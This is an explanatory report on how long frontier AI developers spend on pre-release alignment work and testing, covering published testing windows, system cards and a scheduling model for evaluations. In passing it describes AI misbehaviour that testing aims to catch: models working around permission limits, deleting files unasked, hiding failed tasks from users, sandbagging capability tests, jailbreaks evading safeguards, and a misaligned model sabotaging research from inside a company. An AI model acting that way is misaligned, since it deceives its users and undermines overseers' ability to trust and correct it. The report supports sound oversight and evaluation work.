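# How long pre-release alignment work on a frontier AI model should last

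## What the pre-release period covers and when it starts

The pre-release period of an AI model runs from the first usable version to its release to customers. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, spend this period on alignment work, testing and safeguards. Alignment work is training and testing that aims to make a model act as its developers intend, including when nobody is watching or the model is under pressure. The period has lasted from days to months. Customers run into faults that a few more weeks would have exposed if the period is too short. A long period makes customers wait and loses the developer sales, while its own staff may already be using the model every day.

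Because of that early use inside the company, two people can correctly measure the same model's pre-release period and get lengths that differ by months.

### From pretraining to general release

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well across a huge collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue a page of prose but is a poor assistant. To make it a good one, developers post-train it on example conversations, on judgements of which answers are better, and on tasks such as coding where a program can score the attempt (training on scored attempts is called reinforcement learning). Most alignment work happens during post-training, and so does much of the gain in practical skill, so the model becomes more capable while people are still correcting it.

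Developers save copies of a model's weights during training. These copies are called checkpoints, or snapshots at some companies, and checkpoints from one training run can behave quite differently. When Anthropic published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described problematic actions by early internal versions of the model. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. The checkpoint that a developer intends to ship is the release candidate, and there can be several. Anthropic bases its final judgement of risk on the capabilities of its "production release candidates" and on the trends it saw during training.

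Internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff and systems use a model for purposes other than testing, often starts well before the model is publicly announced. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. This was the first time it had held such a review before wide internal use. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues put the gap between internal availability and the public announcement at six weeks or more.

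OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before any customer sees the model, staff use it for real work, and it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure.

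Releases vary in how widely they make a model available. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* has five categories of planned deployment: internal, limited, controlled, closed release and open release. An open release usually means that anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. A limited release gives access to a chosen group, as when Mythos Preview went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A general release makes a model available to ordinary customers.

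The same weights can be released in more than one way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a single underlying model under two names. Fable, with safeguards, was for everyone, and Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement through November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone asking about such a model's release date needs to specify which configuration they mean.

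Software engineers have released new versions in steps for years, and this report uses two of their terms. A canary is a small share of users or traffic that gets a new version first, so that faults appear while they affect few people. An error budget is the amount of failure a service is allowed in a given period before releases must slow or stop.

### Changing the model, measuring it, and building around it

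Three kinds of work share the pre-release period. Developers change the model's behaviour, they measure that behaviour, and they build safeguards around it.

Changing a model's behaviour requires more post-training, which produces a new checkpoint. For instance, if a model tends to work around permission limits, the developer may train it on tasks where doing so lowers its score.

Measurement tests the model without changing its weights. It includes automated benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and experiments with human participants. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body, sorts tests for dangerous abilities by how closely they resemble the real threat. A developer can compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. It can also test for a particular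 skill that experts believe novices lack and would need to do serious harm. Or it can have participants attempt a substantial part of a simulated attack, some with the model and others with only ordinary resources, and compare how often each group succeeds. These simulations provide the most direct evidence of risk but are the most expensive to run.

Safeguards are separate from the model's weights. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Access limits restrict who may use the model and how much, and developers monitor traffic for misuse or misbehaviour. When Fable 5 came out, an older, less capable model answered queries on certain sensitive topics. Anthropic tuned this mechanism conservatively so that it could release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", accepting that the mechanism would sometimes catch harmless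 requests. It triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Using a blunt safeguard saved some of the days that a more precise one would have needed. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar trade-off, in which developers install safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible test results and finish the detailed assessments while a limited release is under way.

How the period is split between training and measurement matters more than its total length. Suppose two labs each report a 60-day period. One fixes the weights on day 10 and measures the model for 50 days, while the other keeps training until day 55. The second lab may well have the better-behaved model, but it knows much less about the model it is releasing.

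Internal deployment blurs the split further, since it exposes the company to the model's risks while producing evidence about the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had learned. Time spent in internal use therefore has some value as measurement if someone is monitoring the model, but the company has to accept the risk to get that evidence.

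### Where the clock starts and where it stops

The earliest sensible start for the pre-release period is the first capable checkpoint. This is the first version that follows instructions well enough to be worth using or testing, which is a matter of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, so the end of pretraining is usually too soon. Some safety work can begin before that checkpoint, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

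The pre-release period can also be counted from a later point, when the developer has a release candidate, or later still, when outside testers get access. Published figures often use the date testers get access because third parties know it.

The pre-release period can end at internal deployment, limited release or general release. Most people assume general release, which is reasonable for harms that need many users, such as widespread petty misuse. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, argued against relying on that endpoint, on the grounds that thieves can steal weights as soon as they exist, employees can misuse a model nobody outside knows about, and a model with unintended goals could sabotage research from inside the company. Tests that finish after internal use has begun don't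 prevent any of these harms. METR still considers testing before public release necessary, but it wants labs, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well.

Not all companies have met that demand. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025) collects AI companies' answers about their safety practices. According to one response, external "pre-deployment" safety tests, meaning tests before public release, finished after broad internal deployment. According to another, only the external tests on situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence came before broad internal deployment.

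The length of the pre-release period can vary widely depending on which dates mark its start and end, as this invented example shows. A lab saves its first capable checkpoint on 3 March and opens it to staff on 23 March. It keeps training the model and settles on a release candidate on 22 May. Trusted partners get the model on 10 June, outside testers on 24 June, and everyone else on 1 July.

| Clock starts at | Stops at internal deployment (23 March) | Stops at limited release (10 June) | Stops at general release (1 July) |
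|---|---|---|---|
| First capable checkpoint (3 March) | 20 days | 99 days | 120 days |
| Release candidate (22 May) | In use 60 days before the start | 19 days | 40 days |
| Outside testers' access (24 June) | In use 93 days before the start | In use 14 days before the start | 7 days |

The lab could truthfully announce 120 days of pre-release work, and a critic could correctly reply that independent testers had 7 days. Three of the nine cells have no pre-release period because somebody was already using the model when the count began.

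The relevant cell in the table depends on the concern. The 40 days from the release candidate are the best guide to the quality of the product customers received, since earlier tests examined other checkpoints. The lab had 120 days to notice a bad tendency and train it away. For damage to the lab's own systems, only the 20 days before 23 March were precaution, because the lab was exposed after that. The 7 days are a generous upper limit on independent scrutiny. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen cautions that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation. That list of outside testers' access times was compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked by hand.

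### Late changes

Now suppose an outside tester reports on 26 June that the model sometimes deletes files without asking. The lab trains for two more days, saves a new checkpoint on 29 June and ships it on 1 July. The lab can still advertise its 40 days, but customers receive weights that are two days old.

If a developer alters a checkpoint after testing it, the resulting model is partly untested. The same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so training that suppresses one habit can unintentionally change others. For example, a model that has learned to ask before deleting files may also start asking when it should act, or may find another route to the same result. The old test results are still evidence, but they come from a similar model, not the one that shipped. How similar the two are depends on how much training came in between, and the lab can only find out by testing again.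 Two days are enough to rerun automated benchmarks and catch a gross change, but not to repeat weeks of expert red-teaming.

A late fix can still be the right choice, since shipping a known fault to keep the test results valid would be worse in many cases. But retesting the fixed model takes days, and if the schedule has no room for that, the lab has to either ship the fault or release a model it hasn't fully retested.

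Outside testers often evaluate a model before it is final. According to miclchen's list, METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A provider can still change a model's behavior after freezing its weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that a provider can alter classifiers, system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) or the routing of requests between models without new weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's own chat service improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A lab that releases a model with a different system prompt from the one it tested has therefore also made a late change.

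### What a system card contains, and which dates it omits

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, is more than 200 pages long. It covers catastrophic risks, cyber abilities, harmful requests, safety when the models act as agents, alignment, the models' possible welfare, and general capabilities. Except where noted, Anthropic ran the tests on the final snapshots.

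The card is much less help for filling in the table above. Its introduction gives the month in which the model's training knowledge ends, June 2026, but no date for the end of training, the first internal use or the start of testing. The Mythos Preview card is more informative than most because it gives a date for internal use, February 24. Some of what a reader would want is in other documents, such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has separate sections on the review before internal deployment and on unreleased models.

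Thin documentation is common across the field. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, an older and usually shorter form of the same document. More than 90% of them covered technical categories, but often fewer than half covered safety-critical ones. The largest developers do better on substance. Seven of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined published quantitative safety results.

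It is hard to tell which version of a model a published test result describes. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are product lines. Customers can call dated snapshots, such as the one from August 7, 2025, but the card doesn't identify the snapshot that produced the scores. Of the nine, Anthropic came closest to linking results to a version, by naming a fixed version it had tested. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some with safeguards removed. This gives a cautious estimate of the worst case but makes it hard to tell when anyone tested the shipped model. Abraham and Bucknall could not find a way for an outsider to confirm, for any of the nine, that the version customers use is the version in the published tests.

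## How long labs have taken, from the public record

For most frontier models, the public record has only one or two numbers about the pre-release period, usually how long one outside organisation had access to the model. These numbers are good evidence of how labs treat outside testers, but not of how long a lab spent on alignment work, which can go on for months before anyone outside the lab sees the model.

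### Published durations, 2023 to 2026

Some figures in the table below are better supported than others. For most models up to GPT-5.5, the figures come from passages that miclchen's AI-assisted list quotes from system cards and METR's reports. It is worth checking the original before relying on one of these figures.

For later models, the information comes from testers and developers. METR (2026) reported 10 business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, METR (2026) reported the same length of access for Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) published results on Claude Mythos 5 in June but did not say how long its access lasted. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, and Anthropic released that model on November 9. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an initial period of restricted internal use but does not give its length.

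In the table, UK AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and SecureBio is an organisation that tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Release | Published figure | What the clock measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 months | OpenAI's alignment work | OpenAI at launch |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Start of recruiting outside experts to release | Quoted by miclchen |
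| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | Outside testers' access | Quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | About 10 weeks | Red-teamers' first access to release | Quoted by miclchen |
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 12 days | METR's first access to end of its tests | Quoted by miclchen |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 6 days | METR's first access to end of its tests | Quoted by miclchen |
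| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 week | Most of METR's testing | Quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days | METR's access to an earlier checkpoint | Quoted by miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | METR's testing | Quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 4 weeks | METR's first access to release | Quoted by miclchen |
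| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 3 weeks | METR's testing | Quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 7 days | UK AISI's first access to release | Quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks | METR's testing | Quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 8 days | UK AISI's testing | Quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 3 working days | UK AISI's testing | Quoted by miclchen |
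| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 (partners only) | 42 days | First wide internal use to limited release | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days | SecureBio's testing of two checkpoints | Quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Not stated | METR's access | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 10 business days | METR's access | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 (first stage) | Not stated | Restricted use before wide internal use | OpenAI |
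| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 10 business days | METR's access | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 47 days | METR's observations to release | METR, Anthropic |

The six months for GPT-4 is the only figure that measures alignment work itself, and the 42 days for Mythos Preview is the only one counted from internal use. The table does not include Google's Gemini 4 or Meta's Muse Wonder, but their absence is not evidence that the companies withheld their dates.

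### GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. In August 2022, it had started recruiting outside experts to probe and attack the model. According to miclchen, OpenAI did not state how long these experts had access. The six months cover the whole programme, so an expert who joined late could have had the model for a few weeks.

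OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red-teamers to test GPT-4o. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says they had access "several months before deployment". According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, they worked from early March to late June 2024. GPT-4o launched on May 13, so about ten weeks of that work came before launch and about six weeks after. "Several months" fits better if deployment includes the voice mode, which OpenAI released later than the text and image features. The red-teamers tested a series of snapshots from different stages of training, so they could have spent only part of the ten weeks on the version that was released.

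METR, an outside organisation, received o1-mini on August 28, 2024, and o1-preview on September 3. It stopped testing both on September 9, three days before OpenAI released them. METR's 6 days with o1-preview don't include OpenAI's own work on o1, so comparing them with GPT-4's six months doesn't show that pre-release work became much shorter.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On April 11, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, a story summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter. The *Financial Times* also reported that the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time for reducing the risks found. City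 AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", and adds that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

OpenAI told the newspaper that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. Its dispute with the critics was therefore over whether the tests had got worse. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

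Eight sources is a substantial number for an account of change inside one company. But the contrast between six months and a few days is weaker than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. The six months cover everything OpenAI did to align GPT-4, while the days are what particular staff and outside groups had for their evaluations. Some GPT-4 testers may have had only days too. Short windows also existed before the spring of 2025, since METR spent 6 days on o1-preview in September 2024. METR had longer with o3 and o4-mini, about three weeks, and OpenAI released those models in the same month as the story.

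### Have the periods become shorter?

METR's testing windows are the longest run of comparable figures, because METR has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 or early 2025. It had 6 and 12 days for the two o1 models, then about a week each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. Starting with o3 in April 2025, every recorded window has been between two and three weeks. METR had 10 business days, or two calendar weeks, each for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

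METR's time therefore roughly doubled in the spring of 2025 and has stayed near that level, contrary to what the *Financial Times* story would lead a reader to expect. Some of these figures measure access and others measure work, but a difference of a day or two between the two couldn't turn the rise into a fall. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may not conflict, since fifteen working days make three weeks and OpenAI and METR could be describing the same period.

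The time UK AISI has had to test Anthropic's models is less encouraging. It received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before release, which left at most 5 working days. It had 8 days with Opus 4.5, starting on a Thursday, or about 6 working days. It had 3 working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 in the time it had. But three models are too few to show a trend, and CAISI had about a week with each of the two Opus models.

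The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to the passage that miclchen quotes. Only METR's evaluation of GPT-5 comes close. METR received its first checkpoint 20 business days before release and spent three weeks of that time testing. All other windows on record for METR or UK AISI are shorter than 20 days.

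The best support for the claim that these periods have shortened comes from OpenAI's external red-teaming. OpenAI began recruiting red-teamers about seven months before releasing GPT-4, and gave them access to GPT-4o about ten weeks before release. For GPT-5, Microsoft's red team of more than 70 experts spent "several weeks" testing several checkpoints. Most of the apparent shortening happened before 2025. The figures are not fully comparable, because the GPT-4 figure includes recruiting time before anyone had access to the model, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so its team is not independent. Still, recruiting time alone can't easily explain a drop from seven months to ten weeks.

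Another measure is the number of days between an outside tester's results and the release, which is the time a developer has to act on those results. OpenAI released o1-preview 3 days after METR stopped testing it. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, and OpenAI released the model 6 days later. For Anthropic's latest model, Mythos 5.2, the gap was 47 days.

The drawback of the longer gap is that the model may change after outsiders test it. METR's later assessment of AI research at Anthropic calls the snapshot METR tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic made a later version. If so, Anthropic had seven weeks to fix what METR found, but customers got weights that METR may never have tested. A lab that brings outsiders in early should plan to have them test the release candidate too.

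The interval from internal use to release is the hardest to compare over time, because no earlier model in the table has a date for first internal use. The 42 days for Mythos Preview match the gap of six weeks or more that Maheshwari and colleagues give, but we can't tell whether 42 days is short by past standards.

### Faster tests

A shorter period isn't necessarily worse. OpenAI's defence in 2025 was that much of the testing is now automated, and documents from 2026 show how much. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos Preview, an AI investigator starts from a short written instruction and tries to get the model under test to behave badly. Anthropic ran about 2,300 investigations on each model it compared, and many of these investigations included several conversations. The full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview produced tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts,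 more than people could have produced or read by hand in six weeks.

OpenAI reports something similar for Astra. It simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and counted how often monitors flagged serious misbehaviour. Astra drew roughly half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tests each new model on jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) found in earlier testing, so red-teamers don't have to rediscover the same weaknesses.

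Automation does less to speed up work that depends on expert judgement or slow experiments. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview still took many hundreds of hours of expert time. In one outside evaluation, testers gave an early snapshot of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to rediscover. It found four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers said it missed the fifth partly for lack of time, because the experiments are slow and the testing window allowed only a limited number of them. They treated the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

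Some tests have also become too easy to measure what models can do. METR had an early version of Mythos Preview for a limited time in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Mythos 5, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It wanted more time, harder tasks and more information from Anthropic.

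METR has since changed how it uses its two weeks of access, so its work in 2025 and 2026 provides rather different evidence despite taking the same amount of time. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of the company's researchers. METR added a small number of its own tests. Relying on Anthropic's information let METR cover more in 10 business days than its own experiments would have allowed, but it also made METR's conclusion depend more on what Anthropic chose to share.

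### Smaller steps between models

A lab has less to test when a new model differs less from the last one. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and Mythos 5.2 in November, roughly nine to twelve weeks apart. At that pace, spending six months on pre-release work for each model would mean working on two or three at once. Some overlap already exists, since METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from only 22 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

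Mythos 5.1 is an example of a small step. It scored 161.98 on Anthropic's capability score, which combines the results of many benchmarks, compared with 160.73 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. The uncertainty ranges for the three scores overlap heavily. Anthropic could reuse earlier work, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It also skipped some automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

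Reusing a tested safeguard saves time. Dropping a test that no longer distinguishes between models also saves time, but it leaves a gap unless something replaces the test. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, and said the most significant factor in that judgement was its staff's use of the model in their daily work.

The argument that a small step in capability justifies a short period does not cover every recent model. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in capability than most of its previous releases, yet only six weeks passed between wide internal use and release to partners. METR judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks where a program can check the answer, although the version number rose only from 5.1 to 5.2. A developer who defends a short period by pointing to a small step should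 support that claim with measurements made before setting the release date.

### What the public record leaves out

The typical window across all frontier models is probably shorter than the table suggests, because the table includes only models with published windows. Some outside reviewers get no access before release, and a model that nobody outside the lab has tested by then has no window to report, so the table omits it.

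The sources of the published figures have also changed over time. The long figures from 2023 and 2024 are developers' accounts of their own programmes. Most later figures describe the work of a single outside tester, and testers have reason to mention a window they found too short, as METR did when it wrote that its work on o3 and o4-mini took place "over only three weeks". This change would make the published figures fall from months to weeks even if every lab still worked as long as before. It accounts for much of the apparent decline since GPT-4, although it can't explain the drop in OpenAI's expert red-teaming.

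Developers also have a say in what testers publish. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. METR drafted each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. There is no sign that Anthropic removed a duration, and two of the three summaries state one. But a tester that needs access to the next model is in a weak position to insist on publishing a duration that embarrasses the developer.

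The length of internal use is a more serious omission, because developers treat it as evidence. Anthropic wrote that its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker evidence than its August assessment of Mythos 5, since staff had used the newer model less. It did not say how long staff had used either model, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. OpenAI's description of Astra's restricted period has the same problem, since it could fit either a day or a month of use.

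The length of a pre-release period doesn't always show how much work was done. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release earlier in the year over its cyber capability, and then released it in stages. The delay lengthened Astra's pre-release period, but its length doesn't show how much of the extra time went into testing. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* names UK AISI and Apollo Research among the outside testers. To judge their findings, a reader would need to know whether they tested the model before or after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

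The GPT-5.5 release shows why the version tested matters as much as the number of days. SecureBio had 8 days to test two checkpoints, or 4 days each if it split the time evenly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI was unable to verify that the final configuration of the cyber safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that this configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. UK AISI might have had a long testing window and still been unable to check this if the final configuration came too late.

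Developers could close most of these gaps by publishing dates they already have. Each model's system card could list the first capable checkpoint, the first internal use, the day the weights became final and the day each outside tester received them. These dates would be enough to compare one model's pre-release period with the next.

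## Estimating the time from the work to be done

Published durations mostly show how long one outside tester had a model, so a lab can't use them to work out how long its own next model needs. A lab can make a better estimate by listing the tasks, how many days each takes, and what must exist before each can start. The prerequisites matter as much as the task lengths, because five one-week tasks take one week if they run side by side but five weeks if each needs the previous one's result.

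Project planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path. The project can't finish before that chain does, and shortening a task outside the chain saves no time.

### The tasks and their times

Published figures for how long the work takes cover only some of it. The Frontier Model Forum's figures, from April 2025, cover tests of dangerous capabilities but not alignment tests, safeguard tests or outside evaluation. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, gives times for three tiers of testing, which the institute called its "ideal end state". A lab has to estimate the rest from its own records.

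An automated behavioural audit, like the one Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, needs only a checkpoint and prepared scenarios, so it can start at once. People then have to decide whether a strange transcript shows a real tendency or a quirk of the scenario, which is slower. Anthropic's assessment took many hundreds of expert hours. If the total was 600, five experts working full time would need 15 business days. Ten would need about 8, provided the lab has that many and the work can be divided evenly among them.

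Capability tests take longer than they seem to because of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers adjust prompts, give the model tools, fine-tune it and get around its safeguards. UK AISI does this on one set of tasks and measures on another, since tuning and scoring on the same tasks would overstate the model's ability. Testers also have to check low scores, because the model may have refused the task or deliberately underperformed. The lab therefore has to make a helpful-only version of the model for them to test alongside the release candidate.

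The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparisons with earlier models, which rely mostly on automated benchmarks, can be done "within days". Tests for a particular dangerous skill take from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if the first results look worrying. Simulated attacks with human participants cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for each release. A lab that follows this advice can leave them out of the schedule for most releases.

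Expert red-teaming depends on people with rare knowledge, and the lab has to book them before it knows exactly when the model will be ready. UK AISI allows one to two weeks for its standard tier, which includes some red-teaming, and "several weeks" for the tier with full expert red-teaming. Even then the experts usually try each scenario only once.

In interpretability checks, researchers examine the model's internal activity for things its answers may not reveal, such as whether it recognises that it is being tested. Neither organisation says how long these checks take. Researchers can build their tools using earlier checkpoints, but the most useful checks are those that follow up on behaviour found in the audit, so they come after it.

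Outside evaluation starts when the evaluator gets access to the model, and it includes the time needed to get the model running on the evaluator's own systems. According to dates that miclchen collected, METR shared preliminary results for GPT-5 on the 17th business day of its access, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 9th.

Safeguard testing has to wait until the lab knows from capability results which subjects to guard, and until the testers have the safeguards in the configuration that customers will get. UK AISI puts thorough safeguard assessments in its slowest tier, which can take several weeks.

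The lab can't start retraining until it has diagnosed the problem. Retraining time varies more than the time for any other task, because the lab may need only a few hundred new training examples or may have to find out which part of training caused the problem. Retesting can begin once the new checkpoint is ready.

The last step is the decision on release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the people who make it may be separate from the testers and typically have the authority to stop a release. They need a written account of the results that somebody has checked, and preparing it adds time. UK AISI's automated tests take a few days to run, but one to two weeks once quality checks and reporting are included.

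### A schedule with no findings

The hypothetical schedule below is in business days and starts when the lab has a release candidate. The times for capability tests and red-teaming are at the upper end of the one-to-two-week range, and the time for outside evaluation is the three weeks that METR spent on GPT-5. The other times are assumptions.

| Task | Length | Waits for | Runs on days |
|---|---|---|---|
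| Automated behavioural audit | 4 | Release candidate | 1–4 |
| Capability tests with elicitation | 10 | Release candidate | 1–10 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 | Release candidate | 1–10 |
| Outside evaluation | 15 | Release candidate | 1–15 |
| Interpretability checks | 5 | Audit | 5–9 |
| Safeguard testing | 7 | Capability tests | 11–17 |
| Review by decision-makers | 3 | All of the above | 18–20 |

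The tasks add up to 54 days, but the lab can finish in 20 by doing some of them at the same time. The critical path runs from the capability tests through safeguard testing to the review. Outside evaluation could take 2 days longer without delaying anything, and the interpretability checks could take 8 days longer.

The four tasks that start on day 1 each need their own staff and enough computing power. Labs often run short of both just before a release. If one team has to do the capability tests and then the red-teaming, safeguard testing can still start on day 11, but red-teaming ends on day 20 and the review on day 23.

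A lab can also do much of the work before day 1. UK AISI designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the results report before it receives the model, so it can spend most of the test period running and checking the experiments. It has also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier version that resembles the one due for release. How similar the two must be is an open question, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model's final capabilities are hard to predict from early snapshots.

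### What one serious finding adds

Suppose the red-teamers report on day 10 that the model will hide a failed task from its user, and the lab decides it can't release a model that does this. Diagnosis and retraining take 5 days, so a new checkpoint is ready at the end of day 15. The lab repeats the capability tests in a shorter version that takes 5 days. Red-teamers get 5 days with the new checkpoint and outside evaluators get 10. Safeguard testers attack the model and its filters together, so they need their full 7 days after the capability tests. After the 3-day review, the lab finishes on day 30.

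The delay depends heavily on when the fault is found. The table below applies the same repair and retesting times to a fault found at three different points.

| Who finds the fault | Found on day | New checkpoint ready at end of day | Review ends on day | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 20 | None |
| Automated audit | 4 | 9 | 25 | 5 days |
| Expert red-teamers | 10 | 15 | 30 | 10 days |
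| Safeguard testers | 17 | 22 | 37 | 17 days |

A fault found early adds less time than one found late, because the lab can repair it while other tests run. The lab lets the capability tests finish on the old checkpoint while it retrains, then repeats their short form on the new one. If the fault is found late, no other tests are left to run during the repair. The lab should therefore start with the tests most likely to find a serious fault, even if other tests take longer.

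Now suppose the lab had announced a release for day 21. When the new checkpoint arrives, 5 days remain. The review takes 3, which leaves 2 for a retest that takes 12. The lab can move the date, skip most of the retest or ship the old checkpoint with the fault. It could also add a crude filter to block the faulty behavior, but the filter would need testing too. Any serious finding will lead to one of these outcomes if the plan has no spare days on its critical path for dealing with it.

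To include the chance of a finding in the estimate, let *p* be the probability that a round of testing finds a fault that needs retraining, and suppose each such fault adds 10 days, as the red-teamers' did. If *p* stays the same in every round, the lab finishes within 20 days with probability 1 − *p*, and within 20 + 10*n* days with probability 1 − *p*^(*n*+1). The average length is 20 + 10*p*/(1 − *p*) days.

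| Chance of a serious finding per round | Done in 20 days | Done in 30 days | Done in 40 days | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 75% | 94% | 98% | 23 days |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 30 days |

A lab can estimate *p* from its own history by counting how many of its recent release candidates needed retraining after testing. If half of them did, a 20-day plan has an even chance of holding, and the lab should allow 50 days if it wants to meet its date nine times out of ten. The formula is crude, since a second round examines less that is new and may find fewer problems, while retraining may also introduce new faults. But using it is still better than scheduling no repair loop, which amounts to assuming that *p* is zero.

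The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testing windows "build in some flexibility" for unexpected findings and expert consultation, but doesn't say how much. In this example, one repair loop lengthens the original schedule by half.

### What evaluators could not do in a short window

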